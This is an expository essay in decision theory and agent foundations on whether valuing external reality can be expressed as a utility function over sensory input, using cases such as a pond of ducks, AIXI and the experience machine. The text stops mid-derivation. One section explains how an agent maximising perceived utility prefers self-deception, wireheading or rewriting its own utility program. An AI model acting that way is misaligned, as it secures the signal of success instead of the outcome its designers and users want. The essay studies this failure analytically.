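# Whether valuing external reality can be represented by a utility function over sensory input

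## The question: what a utility function can be a function of

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so that an agent prefers the outcomes, and the gambles over outcomes, that score higher. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Agents learn about the world only through their senses, and some writers conclude that the outcomes an agent scores must therefore be sensory too, whatever it seems to care about. Others think this confuses an agent's evidence with its aims. The dispute belongs to the philosophy of decision and to agent foundations, the field that studies idealised agents mathematically.

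A woman who grew up beside a pond has moved to another continent and will never see the pond again, but she wants there to be ducks on it. The case comes from a comment under Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). The commenter added that the aim was not to believe there were many ducks, since a drug could produce that belief. It is hard to see how her concern could be written as a function of what she will see and hear from now on, because the number of ducks can differ between two lives in which she receives the same news. Yet it is also hard to see what a function of anything else would add, because ducks she never gets any sign of cannot change what she does.

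### The agent as a loop

The usual model of an agent is a loop. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$, one item of sensory input. In the version of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a percept consists of an observation and, in some models, a reward, which is a number that the agent receives as a score. The record of the loop up to a given time is the interaction history:

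$$h_t = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_t e_t$$

For the woman, $a_1$ might be a letter to the warden of the pond and $e_1$ the warden's reply. The world history is everything that happens, whether or not she perceives it, including what the ducks do, the warden's walk round the pond and the weather there.

An example from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) introduces the other parts. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The consequences in this table are Savage's, and the utilities in brackets are only illustrative.

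| Action | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (7) | five-egg omelette (8) |

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before it has any percepts, such as a 1 in 5 chance that the egg is rotten. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Using the saucer has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 7 = 8.6$, compared with 8 for the bowl and 7.2 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should use the saucer.

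Now let the cook sniff the shell first, and suppose that every rotten egg smells off and so does one good egg in twenty. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, here of rottenness given the smell:

$$P(\text{rotten} \mid \text{smell}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{5}{6}$$

With that probability, throwing the egg away has the highest expected utility (about 7.8, against 7.3 for the saucer and 1.7 for the bowl). If there is no smell, the egg is certainly good and should go into the bowl. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every interaction history, such as "sniff; if it smells off, throw it away; if not, break it into the bowl". Before the sniff, this policy has an expected utility of 9.48, compared with 8.6 for the best choice without sniffing. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

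Much of the literature on this subject uses AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Hutter in 2000 that no computer could run. It has the same parts as the cook, on a larger scale. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as giving some probability to every environment in a vast class and picking the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Its prior gives environment $\nu$ a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$, so simpler environments start out more probable.

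### What the axioms leave open

A ranking of outcomes fixes only their order. To measure how much better one outcome is than another, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

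Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist exactly when the agent's preferences meet four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if $B$ is at least as good as $A$, and $C$ at least as good as $B$, then $C$ is at least as good as $A$.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$ in the ranking, some lottery between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
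- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Real people violate independence in well-known experiments, so the theorem describes an idealised agent.

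A utility function in this sense summarizes preferences and need not measure pleasure or any other quantity inside the agent. The axioms constrain only the pattern of those preferences. The theorist chooses the set of outcomes beforehand, and the proof is the same whether the outcomes are holidays, percepts, or worlds with different numbers of ducks.

Savage dropped the assumption that the agent is given its probabilities. He started from states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about, and consequences, which it cares about. In his theory, an act is a function from states to consequences, like a row of the egg table. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz contrasts this with von Neumann's theory, in which a gamble is a probability distribution over goods. Savage derived both a probability function over states and a utility function over consequences from the agent's preferences between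 acts, provided those preferences meet his axioms.

Savage defined a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person" and suggested calling consequences states of the person, as opposed to states of the world. Read alone, that definition would exclude the ducks in a pond on another continent. But his list of possible consequences includes the well-being of others, the will of God and "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned", which covers the ducks. His definition is therefore weak support for confining utility to experience. Richard Jeffrey's later theory has no such tension. Spohn (1992) reports in *The Utility of Pleasure Is a Pain for Decision Theory* that Jeffrey assigned basic utilities to complete possible worlds.

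### The candidates for the domain

A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to. Hubinger and Xu's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies the possible domains by separating the agent from its environment and tracing how each affects the other. The state of the environment produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. An agent might assign utility to environment states, observations, internal states, or actions.

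Hubinger and Xu model an environment-based agent as a machine that wants paperclips. It sees only a computer monitor, 1080 by 1920 pixels, and acts only through a keyboard and mouse, but they define its utility as the number of paperclips in the state of the environment. An observation-based agent values its sensory input. Their examples are a robot that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality and a program that values seeing a high score in a video game. An agent that cares only about being happy has a utility function over its internal states. A "twitch-bot", which has no sensors and wants only to twitch, has a utility function over its actions.

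Utility functions often depend on more than one of these. Someone who wants the most good for the world but refuses to lie to bring it about values both environmental states and actions. Someone who values both the state of the world and their own happiness combines environment and internal state. A question-answering system that values different answers to different questions combines internal state and action.

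Hubinger and Xu count most traditional agents as environment-based. *Values*, a page of a wiki on agent foundations, likewise treats world states as the standard domain. It grants that an agent could hold values directly over its observations, but calls this "a fairly impoverished type of value structure". Spohn argues that the standard derivation of expected utilities fails under a certain causal structure, which is very common when the domain contains psychological states that the agent values for their own sake. Restricting the domain to experiences may therefore cause problems, even though experiences are certainly the agent's own.

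### What "over sensory input" can mean

Hubinger and Xu score each time step separately, and their agents maximise the expected sum. Some preferences do not fit that form. If the woman wants each year's letter to report more ducks than the last, she cares about an order among the letters, and no score for single letters, added up over the years, will express it. So besides the kind of thing an agent values, it matters how much of the record the function takes in. Suppose that the warden writes to the woman once a year:

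| Domain | What the utility may depend on | Two cases that always get the same number |
|---|---|---|
| Latest percept, $e_t$ | this year's letter | good letters every year; a good letter this year after many bad ones |
| All percepts, $e_1 \dots e_t$ | every letter so far | letters she got by paying for a count; identical letters she got by paying for flattery |
| Interaction history, $a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t$ | every letter, and everything she did | an honest warden; a dishonest one who sends the same replies to the same requests |
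| World history | anything that happens, including the ducks | none |

A utility function "over sensory input" may mean a function of the latest percept, of all the percepts, or of the whole interaction history. Strictly, the phrase covers only percepts, but writers often stretch it to include the interaction history, because an agent's record of its own actions is also internal to the agent. In the woman's case, if only percepts count, the letters she bought as flattery are worth as much to her as an honest report with the same words. A function of the interaction history can assign the letters a lower utility, because the history includes her request for flattery.

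Peter de Blanc, in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals that the agent receives from the world. He gives pleasure minus pain as an example and the number of living humans as a counterexample. A world-determined utility function may depend on anything in the world history. Percepts are part of the world history, so every perception-determined function is also a function of world histories. It is harder to establish whether a world-determined function can be expressed as a function of percepts, or at least of the interaction history.

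Standard AIXI is perception-determined, since rewards arrive in its percepts and it maximises their sum. Wyeth and Hutter generalise it to utility functions over entire interaction histories, including actions, and allow the histories to be infinite. Some of these utility functions have no optimal policy. In their example, an agent receives a single reward, $1 - 1/t$, at the step $t$ when it first presses a button. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a larger reward, but never pressing gives none. To rule out such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that what happens very late can change the total only a little.

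### Computing, representing, valuing

Arguments about the ducks tend to run three questions together.

An agent can compute only from the information it has. The woman has her letters, her memories and whatever she believed before the letters came, so she must calculate from those and not from the pond itself. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* distinguishes a utility function from the program that calculates its value. A designer wants an agent to optimise $U$, a function over states of the universe, and writes a program, CalculateUtility, that works out the value of $U$ from the agent's current knowledge.

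What can represent the agent's behaviour? On this question choices are the only evidence, and they leave a great deal open. Hubinger and Xu imagine Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. An observer can still describe her as caring only about her observations, by supposing that she intensely dislikes the observation of entering the simulation. The description fits everything she does, but it is more complicated, and Hubinger and Xu suggest preferring the simpler one. Simplicity does not always decide. A thermostat's observations match its internal states one to one, so it is equally simple to say that it "wants" a certain reading and that it "wants" a certain internal state. Behaviour does exclude some descriptions. If the whole environment is one switch, and an optimal agent flips it at every step although it could leave it alone, the agent is not simply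 after one position of the switch. (Even this takes for granted that the agent is not indifferent between the positions and that its preference stays the same over time.)

Economists who identify preference with choice behaviour have little room to ask what an agent values beyond what it chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, two agents could make all the same choices for different reasons. Hubinger and Xu describe two such agents, one that wants certain observations and one that wants a certain state of the world. Neither knows that it could fool its own sensors, so they act alike, and we could tell them apart only by inspecting their internal mechanisms. People also have some evidence about themselves that no observer has. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*,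 mention introspection as a source of evidence about how an agent sees a decision problem, and the woman would presumably appeal to it if someone told her that all she wanted was good letters.

De Blanc wrote his post against people who would tell her that. They decide what she can value based on the inputs she has to compute from.

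## The argument that an agent can only value its own inputs, and the reply

In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, de Blanc describes the argument he means to attack, which is that agents can only value their own inputs. A commenter under the post defends a stricter argument for this conclusion. A third argument starts from the physiology of the senses and leads to a similar conclusion.

### Screening off, sense data and lost magnitudes

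De Blanc's opponents begin with a relation from probability theory. Suppose a patient never sees the result of a blood test, only the doctor's letter about it. The letter screens off the test from the patient's decision: whatever the test found, the same letter leads to the same decision. An agent's mind stands between the world and its choices in the same way. The screening-off argument then runs:

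1. The state of an agent's mind screens off the state of the outside world from its decisions.
2. So the agent's utility function takes a state of mind as its argument, not a state of the world.
3. So when the agent chooses between outcomes, it can judge only the experiences it anticipates, not the external consequences.

People who accept this argument also use it to explain apparent counterexamples. If a woman says she would willingly die to save others, they reply that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

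The commenter's version, the sense-data argument, is about access and not about decisions:

1. Apart from its genetic inheritance, an adult agent has access only to its perceptions and its own internal state.
2. Access to an internal state works like a further set of sensors, so everything the agent has access to is sense data.
3. A utility function can accept as input only what the agent has access to.
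4. So a utility function can accept only sense data.

The commenter also argues that an agent would have to reconstruct the state of the world from its perceptions before it could apply a world-determined function. Write $h$ for everything the agent has perceived, $r$ for the reconstruction and $U$ for the function over worlds. The agent then calculates $U(r(h))$, which is a function of $h$. The woman with the pond, for example, reads her letters, concludes that there are 50 ducks and feels correspondingly pleased. A device that calculated her degree of pleasure directly from the letters, without estimating the number of ducks, would give the same result. The commenter infers that the world-determined functions an agent can calculate are a subset of the perception-determined ones.

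The physiological argument concerns human brains in particular. A pair of blue jeans looks the same blue under a lamp and in full sunlight, although far more light reaches the eye outdoors. The retina signals differences from the average light around it, and the absolute level never gets any further. Hearing adjusts in a similar way between a quiet room and a rock concert, and the skin soon stops signalling the presence of clothes. This gives the lost-magnitude argument:

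1. The senses discard the absolute intensity of a stimulus and pass on only its difference from a reference level.
2. The brain has no other source of information about that intensity.
3. A brain cannot assign a value to something about which it has no information.
4. So a brain cannot value objective intensities, and perhaps it cannot value objective states of affairs at all.

If only a shock of 140 volts could cure a neurological disorder, it might seem that nothing in the patient's brain could value 140 volts above 120, because no nerve carries a count of volts. Experiments on choice seem to support this argument. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a choice between two responses to a disease. When one response was described as saving 200 lives, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when the same response was described by the 400 deaths it would leave. People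 appear to respond to a gain or loss from some reference point rather than to the outcome itself.

### De Blanc's reply

De Blanc answers the screening-off argument with two diagrams of a person deciding between plans. In both, a large box stands for the person's present mind. Inside it are several possible futures, and each of these contains a small box for the person's mind as it would be in that future. The calculation has the same steps in both diagrams:

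1. The person takes a plan and models the futures it might lead to.
2. She gives each modelled future a score.
3. She averages the scores, weighted by the probabilities of the futures.

The diagrams differ only at the second step. In one, the score comes from the small box. She subtracts the pain she would feel in that future from the pleasure. In the other, the score can depend on anything in the modelled future, such as how many people there are or how many of them have ice cream cones. Her preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in both cases. According to de Blanc, the reduction argument's basic error is to confuse the large box, her present mind, with the small ones, her extrapolated future minds. The inputs to her calculation are all in her present mind, but they need not come from her extrapolated future mind.

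The pond is a small example, with invented numbers. The woman can spend some money on a fence against foxes, and then the warden will be too busy to write to her again. Or she can pay the warden to write that there are 50 ducks, whatever the foxes do.

| Plan | Modelled future | Probability | Ducks on the pond | Ducks reported to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | the fence holds | 0.8 | 50 | 0 |
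| Fence | the fence fails | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Letters | the foxes get in | 1 | 10 | 50 |

If she scores futures by the number of ducks on the pond, the fence scores $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 10 = 42$ and the letters score 10. If she scores them by the number of ducks reported to her, the fence scores 0 and the letters score 50. She can do either calculation in her head with the same information. Both rely on predictions, since she has neither counted the ducks nor received the letters when she chooses.

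That last point seriously weakens the screening-off argument. Its first premise, that only what is in the woman's mind can affect what she decides, is true. But that premise is about her mind now, and the conclusion is about her mind later. If her utility function depended only on her present state of mind, it would give every plan the same score, since that state is the same whichever plan she chooses. To rank the plans, the function needs something that varies between them, which is the future she models for each. A modelled future can contain ducks as easily as letters. So de Blanc can accept the first premise and reject the step to the second or, if the second means only that the calculation uses the contents of her mind, reject the step to the third.

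One commenter objected that the first diagram is fully general, because the extrapolation of the future could move into the utility function. One can indeed define a function that takes the present mind and a plan, does all the modelling internally and returns a number. But such a function can count modelled ducks, so anyone who calls it a function of the mind can no longer claim that external consequences cannot matter.

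The reply to the sense-data argument is to deny its third premise, that a utility function can accept only what the agent has access to. If "access" means having received something, the premise rules out too much. No agent has yet received its future sense data, so it could value neither the ducks nor the letters. If "access" means being able to model something from what one has received, the agent has access to both the letters and the ducks.

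The formula $U(r(h))$ is nonetheless correct, since an agent has to compute from its history. The mistake is to treat $U(r(h))$ as the same function as $U$. Suppose that foxes have eaten 40 of the 50 ducks and the news has not reached the woman. Then $U$ gives the value of 10 ducks, while $U(r(h))$ gives the value of 50. She is using the second as an estimate of the first, and her estimate is wrong. Had she cared about the estimate for its own sake, there would be nothing for her to be wrong about, and the news, when it came, would not tell her that things had been worse than she thought. (How much a function over histories can preserve of a function over worlds is a mathematical question with an exact answer, which depends on what the agent's actions can do to its evidence.)

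The lost-magnitude argument fails at its second and third premises. The patient who needs 140 volts can read a voltmeter. The retina may lose the dial's absolute brightness, but it preserves the needle's position, so the patient can infer the voltage and want a particular one. People learn about most of what they care about indirectly. A saver with two dollars in the bank would rather have two million, though the saver can't sense the balance directly. The physiology supports a narrower claim, that a mechanism that attaches value directly to sensory stimuli cannot attach it to their absolute intensities. This constrains theories of human motivation, but it doesn't prevent a brain from valuing something it has inferred.

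Framing effects are a more serious problem for anyone hoping to find a tidy utility function in a human, but they are no reason to define that function over experiences instead of the external world. The same holiday can seem better or worse depending on whether a person thinks about the sunny days or the rainy ones, so a utility function over experiences would have the same problem.

### What kind of refutation this is

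Some readers of de Blanc's post thought he had refuted nothing. One took him to be arguing that a utility function need not be defined over states of mind because a state of the universe is more general than a state of mind, and called this a non sequitur. Another replied that this summary misunderstood de Blanc, who was attacking a specific inference from the fact that we can only evaluate things using our minds to the conclusion that we can only care about states of our minds.

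Another commenter found the reply trivial, arguing that a utility function determined by perception cannot also take features of the wider modelled future as inputs. On this view, de Blanc merely chose a different domain for the utility function, and a domain cannot be refuted. The commenter's example was a utility function that counts the paperclips perceived in one's field of vision, which is coherent even though it assigns no value to the outside universe.

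The example of an agent that values perceiving paperclips is sound, but it does not refute de Blanc. He needs only to show that an agent could have another kind of utility function, whereas his opponents need to show that no agent could. An agent that values perceiving paperclips can be coherent without ruling out a coherent agent that values ducks themselves. The example does limit what follows from de Blanc's reply, which does not show that any particular agent or person values anything external.

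De Blanc doubts that a human being could feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments, as the story about the dying rescuer requires. He suspects that brains represent pain and joy with something like tally marks rather than digits, so they cannot represent very large amounts, but he admits that he has no good reference for this. Several commenters thought the psychological question was more important than he did, and one complained that the post does not adequately separate how human utility works from how it should work. Another predicted that the first reasonably intelligent machines would follow the first diagram because such machines are much easier to build, and added that most animals seem to work that way too, judging by their response to drugs. This prediction about which agents get built may be fair, and it is compatible with everything in the reply.

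A commenter who agreed with de Blanc defended the researchers who did use perception-determined functions. The commenter said that these researchers, in AI and philosophy, were not confused and had adopted the assumption to prove theorems, as Hutter did with AIXI. Two years later the same commenter found a paper by Daniel Dewey that used such functions but contained no theorems. De Blanc had advised Dewey, and the commenter wondered whether de Blanc had changed his mind.

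Some of the reduction's appeal may come from the word "utility". Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* instead uses the word for how much an agent wants an outcome, for whatever reason. On this definition, psychological hedonism, the view that people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and pain, is at most a contingent fact about human beings. We can imagine a soldier who intentionally chooses a painful death to save her comrades, and a theory of choice should be able to describe her even if no such soldier has ever existed.

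A hedonist might grant that the soldier is conceivable but call her irrational. Schwarz replies that her beliefs are accurate and she chooses the act that will achieve what she wants, so if anything is wrong with her, it is what she wants. Defining utility as pleasure would misplace the fault, because it would imply that she fails to maximise expected utility.

### Two rules for a program

A programmer can build both kinds of agent. *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, a 2010 post by JGWeissman, shows how easy it is to build the wrong one by accident. An agent can use CalculateUtility, the program that estimates the designer's utility function $U$ from the agent's current knowledge, to compare actions in two ways.

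Write $K$ for what the agent knows now, $K'$ for what it will believe after acting, $V$ for the output of CalculateUtility and $w$ for the resulting state of the universe. An agent that maximises perceived utility asks what the program will return once the action is over. It picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[\,V(K') \mid K, a\,]$$

An agent that maximises utility predicts the state of the universe and applies its present evaluation to that. It picks the action with the highest value of

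$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid K, a\,]$$

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* tests the rules on a choice between deception and achievement. The paper uses symbols for the values, which the table below replaces with numbers. Option A makes the agent believe that the universe is in a state worth 9, when it will really be in a state worth 2. Option B brings about a state worth 5, and the agent will know it.

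| | Future output of the program | Present evaluation of the predicted state |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 2 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 |
| Choice | A | B |

The agent that maximises perceived utility chooses A, knowing that the universe will end up in the state worth 2. The true value of A plays no part in its calculation, so it would still choose A if that value were minus 1,000. JGWeissman calls this wireheading, the usual name for securing the signal of success instead of success itself.

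The rule sounds reasonable because in ordinary conditions it gives the right answer. Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 8 or a state worth 2. If the agent will find out which, the program will later return 8 or 2, with an average of 5. If it will never find out but remembers the odds, the program will return 5. The present evaluation of the gamble is 5 as well. For an agent that remembers what it did and updates its beliefs correctly, the expected value of its later estimate always equals its present estimate:

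$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid K'] \,\big|\, K, a\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[\,U(w) \mid K, a\,]$$

Option A breaks this equality because it leaves the agent with a belief that its present knowledge does not support. To do this, the action must make the agent forget what it did or interfere with how it reasons. JGWeissman remarks that we might have expected the faulty rule to work, since we built the agent to have beliefs that match the universe. The rule fails when one of the available actions can undo that part of the design.

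An agent could also alter the program itself. Suppose it can make CalculateUtility return 100 for every state, but doing so would leave the universe in a state worth 3 under the original program. An agent that maximises the program's future output prefers making this change to both A and B, while an agent that uses its present evaluation values the change at 3 and still chooses B. The literature on the delusion box, a device that lets an agent set its own percepts, develops this contrast further.

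Choosing by your present desires can differ from choosing by the satisfaction you will feel later, even when nobody is deceived. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example. Suppose you must decide now how many drinks to have tonight. Sober, you prefer one drink to none or two, but after one drink you often want another. Your present desires give one drink a value of 5 and the other options 2. Tonight, you would give 2 to having had none, 3 to having had only one and 5 to having had two, each judged by the desires that option leaves you with. If you go by your present desires, you will order one drink. If you maximise the satisfaction you will feel tonight, you will order two. Schwarz notes that one might argue for letting the later desires guide a rational agent, so the second policy is not clearly a mistake.

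An agent that maximises perceived utility is also coherent. It has a consistent utility function, though not the one its designer intended, and it is a poor optimiser only by the standard of $U$. The example matters for the reduction because the two rules start from the same information, $K$, and choose differently. If agents could only value their own future states, the second rule would be impossible to follow or would always agree with the first. However, the example assumes that the designer can write down $U$ and that the agent's model represents the things $U$ is about, and neither is easy to arrange.

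### A sick friend, a hundred dollars

A commenter on *The Domain of Your Utility Function* proposed a choice that lets readers test the two rules on themselves. Your best friend is deathly ill, and you must choose between two pills. If your friend swallows pill A, he will recover, but he will release a pheromone that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet him again. If you swallow pill B, he will die, but you will always believe that he recovered and lives somewhere far away, such as another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him.

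The commenter expected most people to choose pill A. Someone who cared only about future experience would choose B, because A brings grief and B brings contentment. The example works well because the better outcome for the friend comes with the worse experience for you. In everyday life, good outcomes and good experiences usually go together, so it is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour which one a person wants.

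Another reader suggested that if you cannot distinguish the hallucinations from the real friend, they might be just as sapient as he is, in which case pill B creates a person as well as losing one. Changing the example so that pill B produces only the comforting belief that he is alive, without the conversations, avoids this problem. The experience is then a little less attractive, but still better than a lifetime of believing that your friend is dead.

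Beck reaches a very different verdict on a similar choice. In the film *The Matrix*, the hero can take a blue pill and stay in a simulated world, or a red pill and wake up in the real one. In *You Won't Know the Difference So You Can't Make the Choice*, Beck finds no reason to prefer either pill and treats the choice as unimportant. De Blanc's reply blocks the inference in the title. You choose before you take the pill, when you may still know the difference even if you won't afterwards, just as you know which pill will save your sick friend when you stand over him.

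A commenter on the same post proposed a blunter test, which is whether you would kill someone for 100 dollars if a drug or hypnosis could then remove the memory and you could never find out. The commenter predicted that people with perception-determined utility functions would say yes and everyone else no. Hardly anybody says yes, but the replies raised other reasons for saying no. A person might refuse out loud and accept in private, so the commenter changed the question from what you would say to what you would do. One reader would not trust a stranger who claimed to be able to make the consequences of a murder disappear for so little money, and the commenter agreed to add that there would be no other consequences for you. Another reader knew many people who might say yes for 100,000 dollars. This shows at most that some people would trade a stranger's life for money, since an agent that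 cares about the world can also care about money.

The drug erases the memory of the killing, but the killer still has to live through it, a flaw not mentioned in those replies. A person who cared only about experience, including moments later forgotten, might refuse because the act would be horrible. The example would isolate concern for the victim only if the killing were painless for the killer too, perhaps done by pressing a button and followed at once by amnesia. The sick friend is a better case in this respect, because swallowing a pill is no more unpleasant than handing one over.

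### The experience machine and its surveys

The best-known case of this kind is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. The machine would give you whatever experiences you wanted for the rest of your life, and you would not know that you were in it. Nozick held that we would and should choose reality instead. Many philosophers treated this as a decisive argument against theories on which a person's well-being depends only on their mental states.

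When researchers asked people, their answers depended heavily on the details of the scenario. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave each student one of seven versions. Of the 79 who received Nozick's own version, 66 preferred reality. In an earlier study, from 2010, Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Each of his three versions went to 24 students. In the negative version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, in the positive one they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the neutral one did not describe their real life. Only 3 of the 24 who faced prison chose reality.

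Prison is an obvious reason to stay in a machine, but De Brigard attributed the responses more broadly to status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to remain as they are. Both Nozick's readers, who were asked about entering a machine, and De Brigard's students, who were asked about leaving one, would have to give up the lives they had. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger named Boris. In a 2011 survey, 48 per cent thought Boris should connect to a machine, and 60 per cent did in a version that also neutralised the status quo. Weijers concluded that the final form of this scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that base well-being on mental states.

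In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) gave 140 people in the United States a cleaned-up version of Nozick's scenario. It is 2062, and they have one chance to enter a machine permanently. They have tried one before, and know that life inside is far more enjoyable and varied and that they will not realise they are in it. They will meet no real people there, only enhanced versions of their favourite ones. Weijers asked them to ignore the effects on family, friends and society, to assume that the machine always works, and to say what would be best for themselves. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had accepted places in machines of their own and could no longer be contacted.

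| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, Nozick's own scenario | 79 students | 84% preferred reality |
| De Brigard, already connected, real life in prison | 24 students | 13% preferred reality |
| Weijers, advice about a stranger | 93 students | 48% said he should connect |
| Weijers, the same with the status quo neutralised | 124 students | 60% said he should connect |
| Weijers, cleaned-up version of Nozick's scenario | 140 US adults | 42% would accept the machine |
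| Weijers, the same with family and friends in machines | 101 US adults | 68% would accept the machine |

The last two rows are ambiguous evidence that people value real contact with particular people more than reality in general. Weijers takes the result to mean that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the addition changes two things at once. People who stay outside lose both their real friends and every experience of having them, which only the machine now offers. Losing the experience would be enough to make the machine more attractive to someone who cared only about experience. But that person should already have accepted the machine in the simpler version, where 58 per cent refused.

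The philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that the groups in De Brigard's surveys were too small, that De Brigard had given too little information about his procedure, and that his scenarios treated relationships differently from Nozick's. When Smith tested a neutral scenario on people of various backgrounds in two countries, 71 per cent wanted to stay in the machine, a fairly similar result to the 59 per cent in one of De Brigard's tests. Smith also argued that no survey could settle the matter, because respondents cannot fully put themselves in the position of someone who faces such a choice. Some of Weijers's respondents could not accept the premises of the story, and justified their answers by saying that life in a machine would lack surprises.

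The exact percentages matter less for the dispute over utility functions than for theories of well-being. The reduction argument is about what any agent can value, so a single person who understands the offer, believes that life in the machine would feel better and still prefers to stay out is a counterexample, even if everyone else plugs in. But Nozick needed refusals that come from a concern with reality, and the work on status quo bias shows that a good number probably have some other source.

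The 2018 survey also asked what would be best for the respondents themselves. A parent might judge that the machine would be best for her but want to stay out for the sake of her children. Her answer would count in favour of the machine, even though a utility function would represent her preference to stay out. The 42 per cent who accepted are therefore weaker evidence for preferences that depend only on perception than they seem.

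### The appeal to present satisfaction

A defender of the reduction can accept all these choices and explain them differently, as one commenter did in what they called a mild defence against de Blanc. Perhaps the woman who says she would die for others says so because it pleases her now to think of herself as that sort of person. If she did sacrifice herself, it would be because destroying this image of herself seemed worse at that moment than dying. On this account, the satisfaction comes when she chooses, so it no longer has to come in the seconds before death.

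The defence works equally well for the sick friend. On this account, you hand over pill A because you could not bear the thought of choosing B, and the years of mistaken grief do not affect your choice. The defence also works better than an appeal to guilt. Another commenter suggested that a survivor's pain at not having saved the others, which can last a lifetime, might outweigh the pleasure of staying alive. That might explain some heroic rescues, but it does not explain choosing pill A, because with pill B you would not know the truth and so would feel no guilt.

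This changes the thesis, however. The conclusion of the screening-off argument was that an agent can judge only the experiences it anticipates. Here the anticipated experiences favour pill B, but the agent chooses A because of how it feels about the options in advance. This is de Blanc's second diagram with feelings in place of the scores. The agent's present feelings can respond to any part of the future it models, including the friend's recovery.

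The defender might still insist that the agent is pursuing its present feeling. Suppose there is also a comfort pill, which will make you feel at peace with whatever you do next. An agent that only wanted to feel satisfied while choosing would take the comfort pill and then pill B. Many people would refuse the comfort pill because they could see that it would lead them to take pill B. The defender can reply that they refuse because the thought of taking it displeases them, and can say the same about any other choice. But then "satisfaction" just means whatever led the agent to choose as it did, so the claim that agents pursue satisfaction is true of every possible agent, including one that cares only about something outside itself, such as ducks.

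Humans may still evaluate outcomes through feelings. A person who felt nothing at the thought of a friend's death might do nothing to prevent it. But those feelings can depend on what we believe will happen to the friend, rather than on what we expect to experience. Suppose you are about to give your friend pill A when you learn that it contains the pheromone and no medicine. Your future experiences will be the same as if it had contained the medicine, since either way you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. You would still put the pill down and look for another one.

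## Translating values over the world into values over histories

An agent can calculate only from its interaction history, but $U(r(h))$ is a crude way to do so because it discards the agent's uncertainty about its reconstruction of the world. If the woman thinks her ducks are probably dead, the function gives her situation the same score as if she had seen their bodies. A better function averages the values of all the worlds consistent with her evidence, weighted by their probability. In the standard model of an agent, this average ranks all her policies exactly as her original concern for the ducks does.

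### The theorem

From here on, $V$ is a utility function over world histories, $w$ is a world history, and $h$ is a complete interaction history, from the agent's first action to its last percept. The translation replaces $V$ with

$$u(h) = \mathbb{E}[V \mid h] = \sum_w P(w \mid h)\, V(w)$$

where $P(w \mid h)$ is the probability of $w$ given the agent's prior and everything in $h$. If $V$ counts ducks, $u(h)$ is the number of ducks to expect after doing and perceiving what $h$ records. If $V$ is 1 when the ducks live and 0 when they die, $u(h)$ is the probability that they live.

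The theorem is that every policy has the same expected $u$ as expected $V$. One might worry that $u$ isn't a single function at all, because what an agent should believe could depend on the policy that produced its history. It doesn't. Let $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ chooses action $a_t$ after the history $h_{t-1}$, which is 1 or 0 if the policy never randomises. For a history of $m$ steps, the probability that $\pi$ leads to both $w$ and $h$ is

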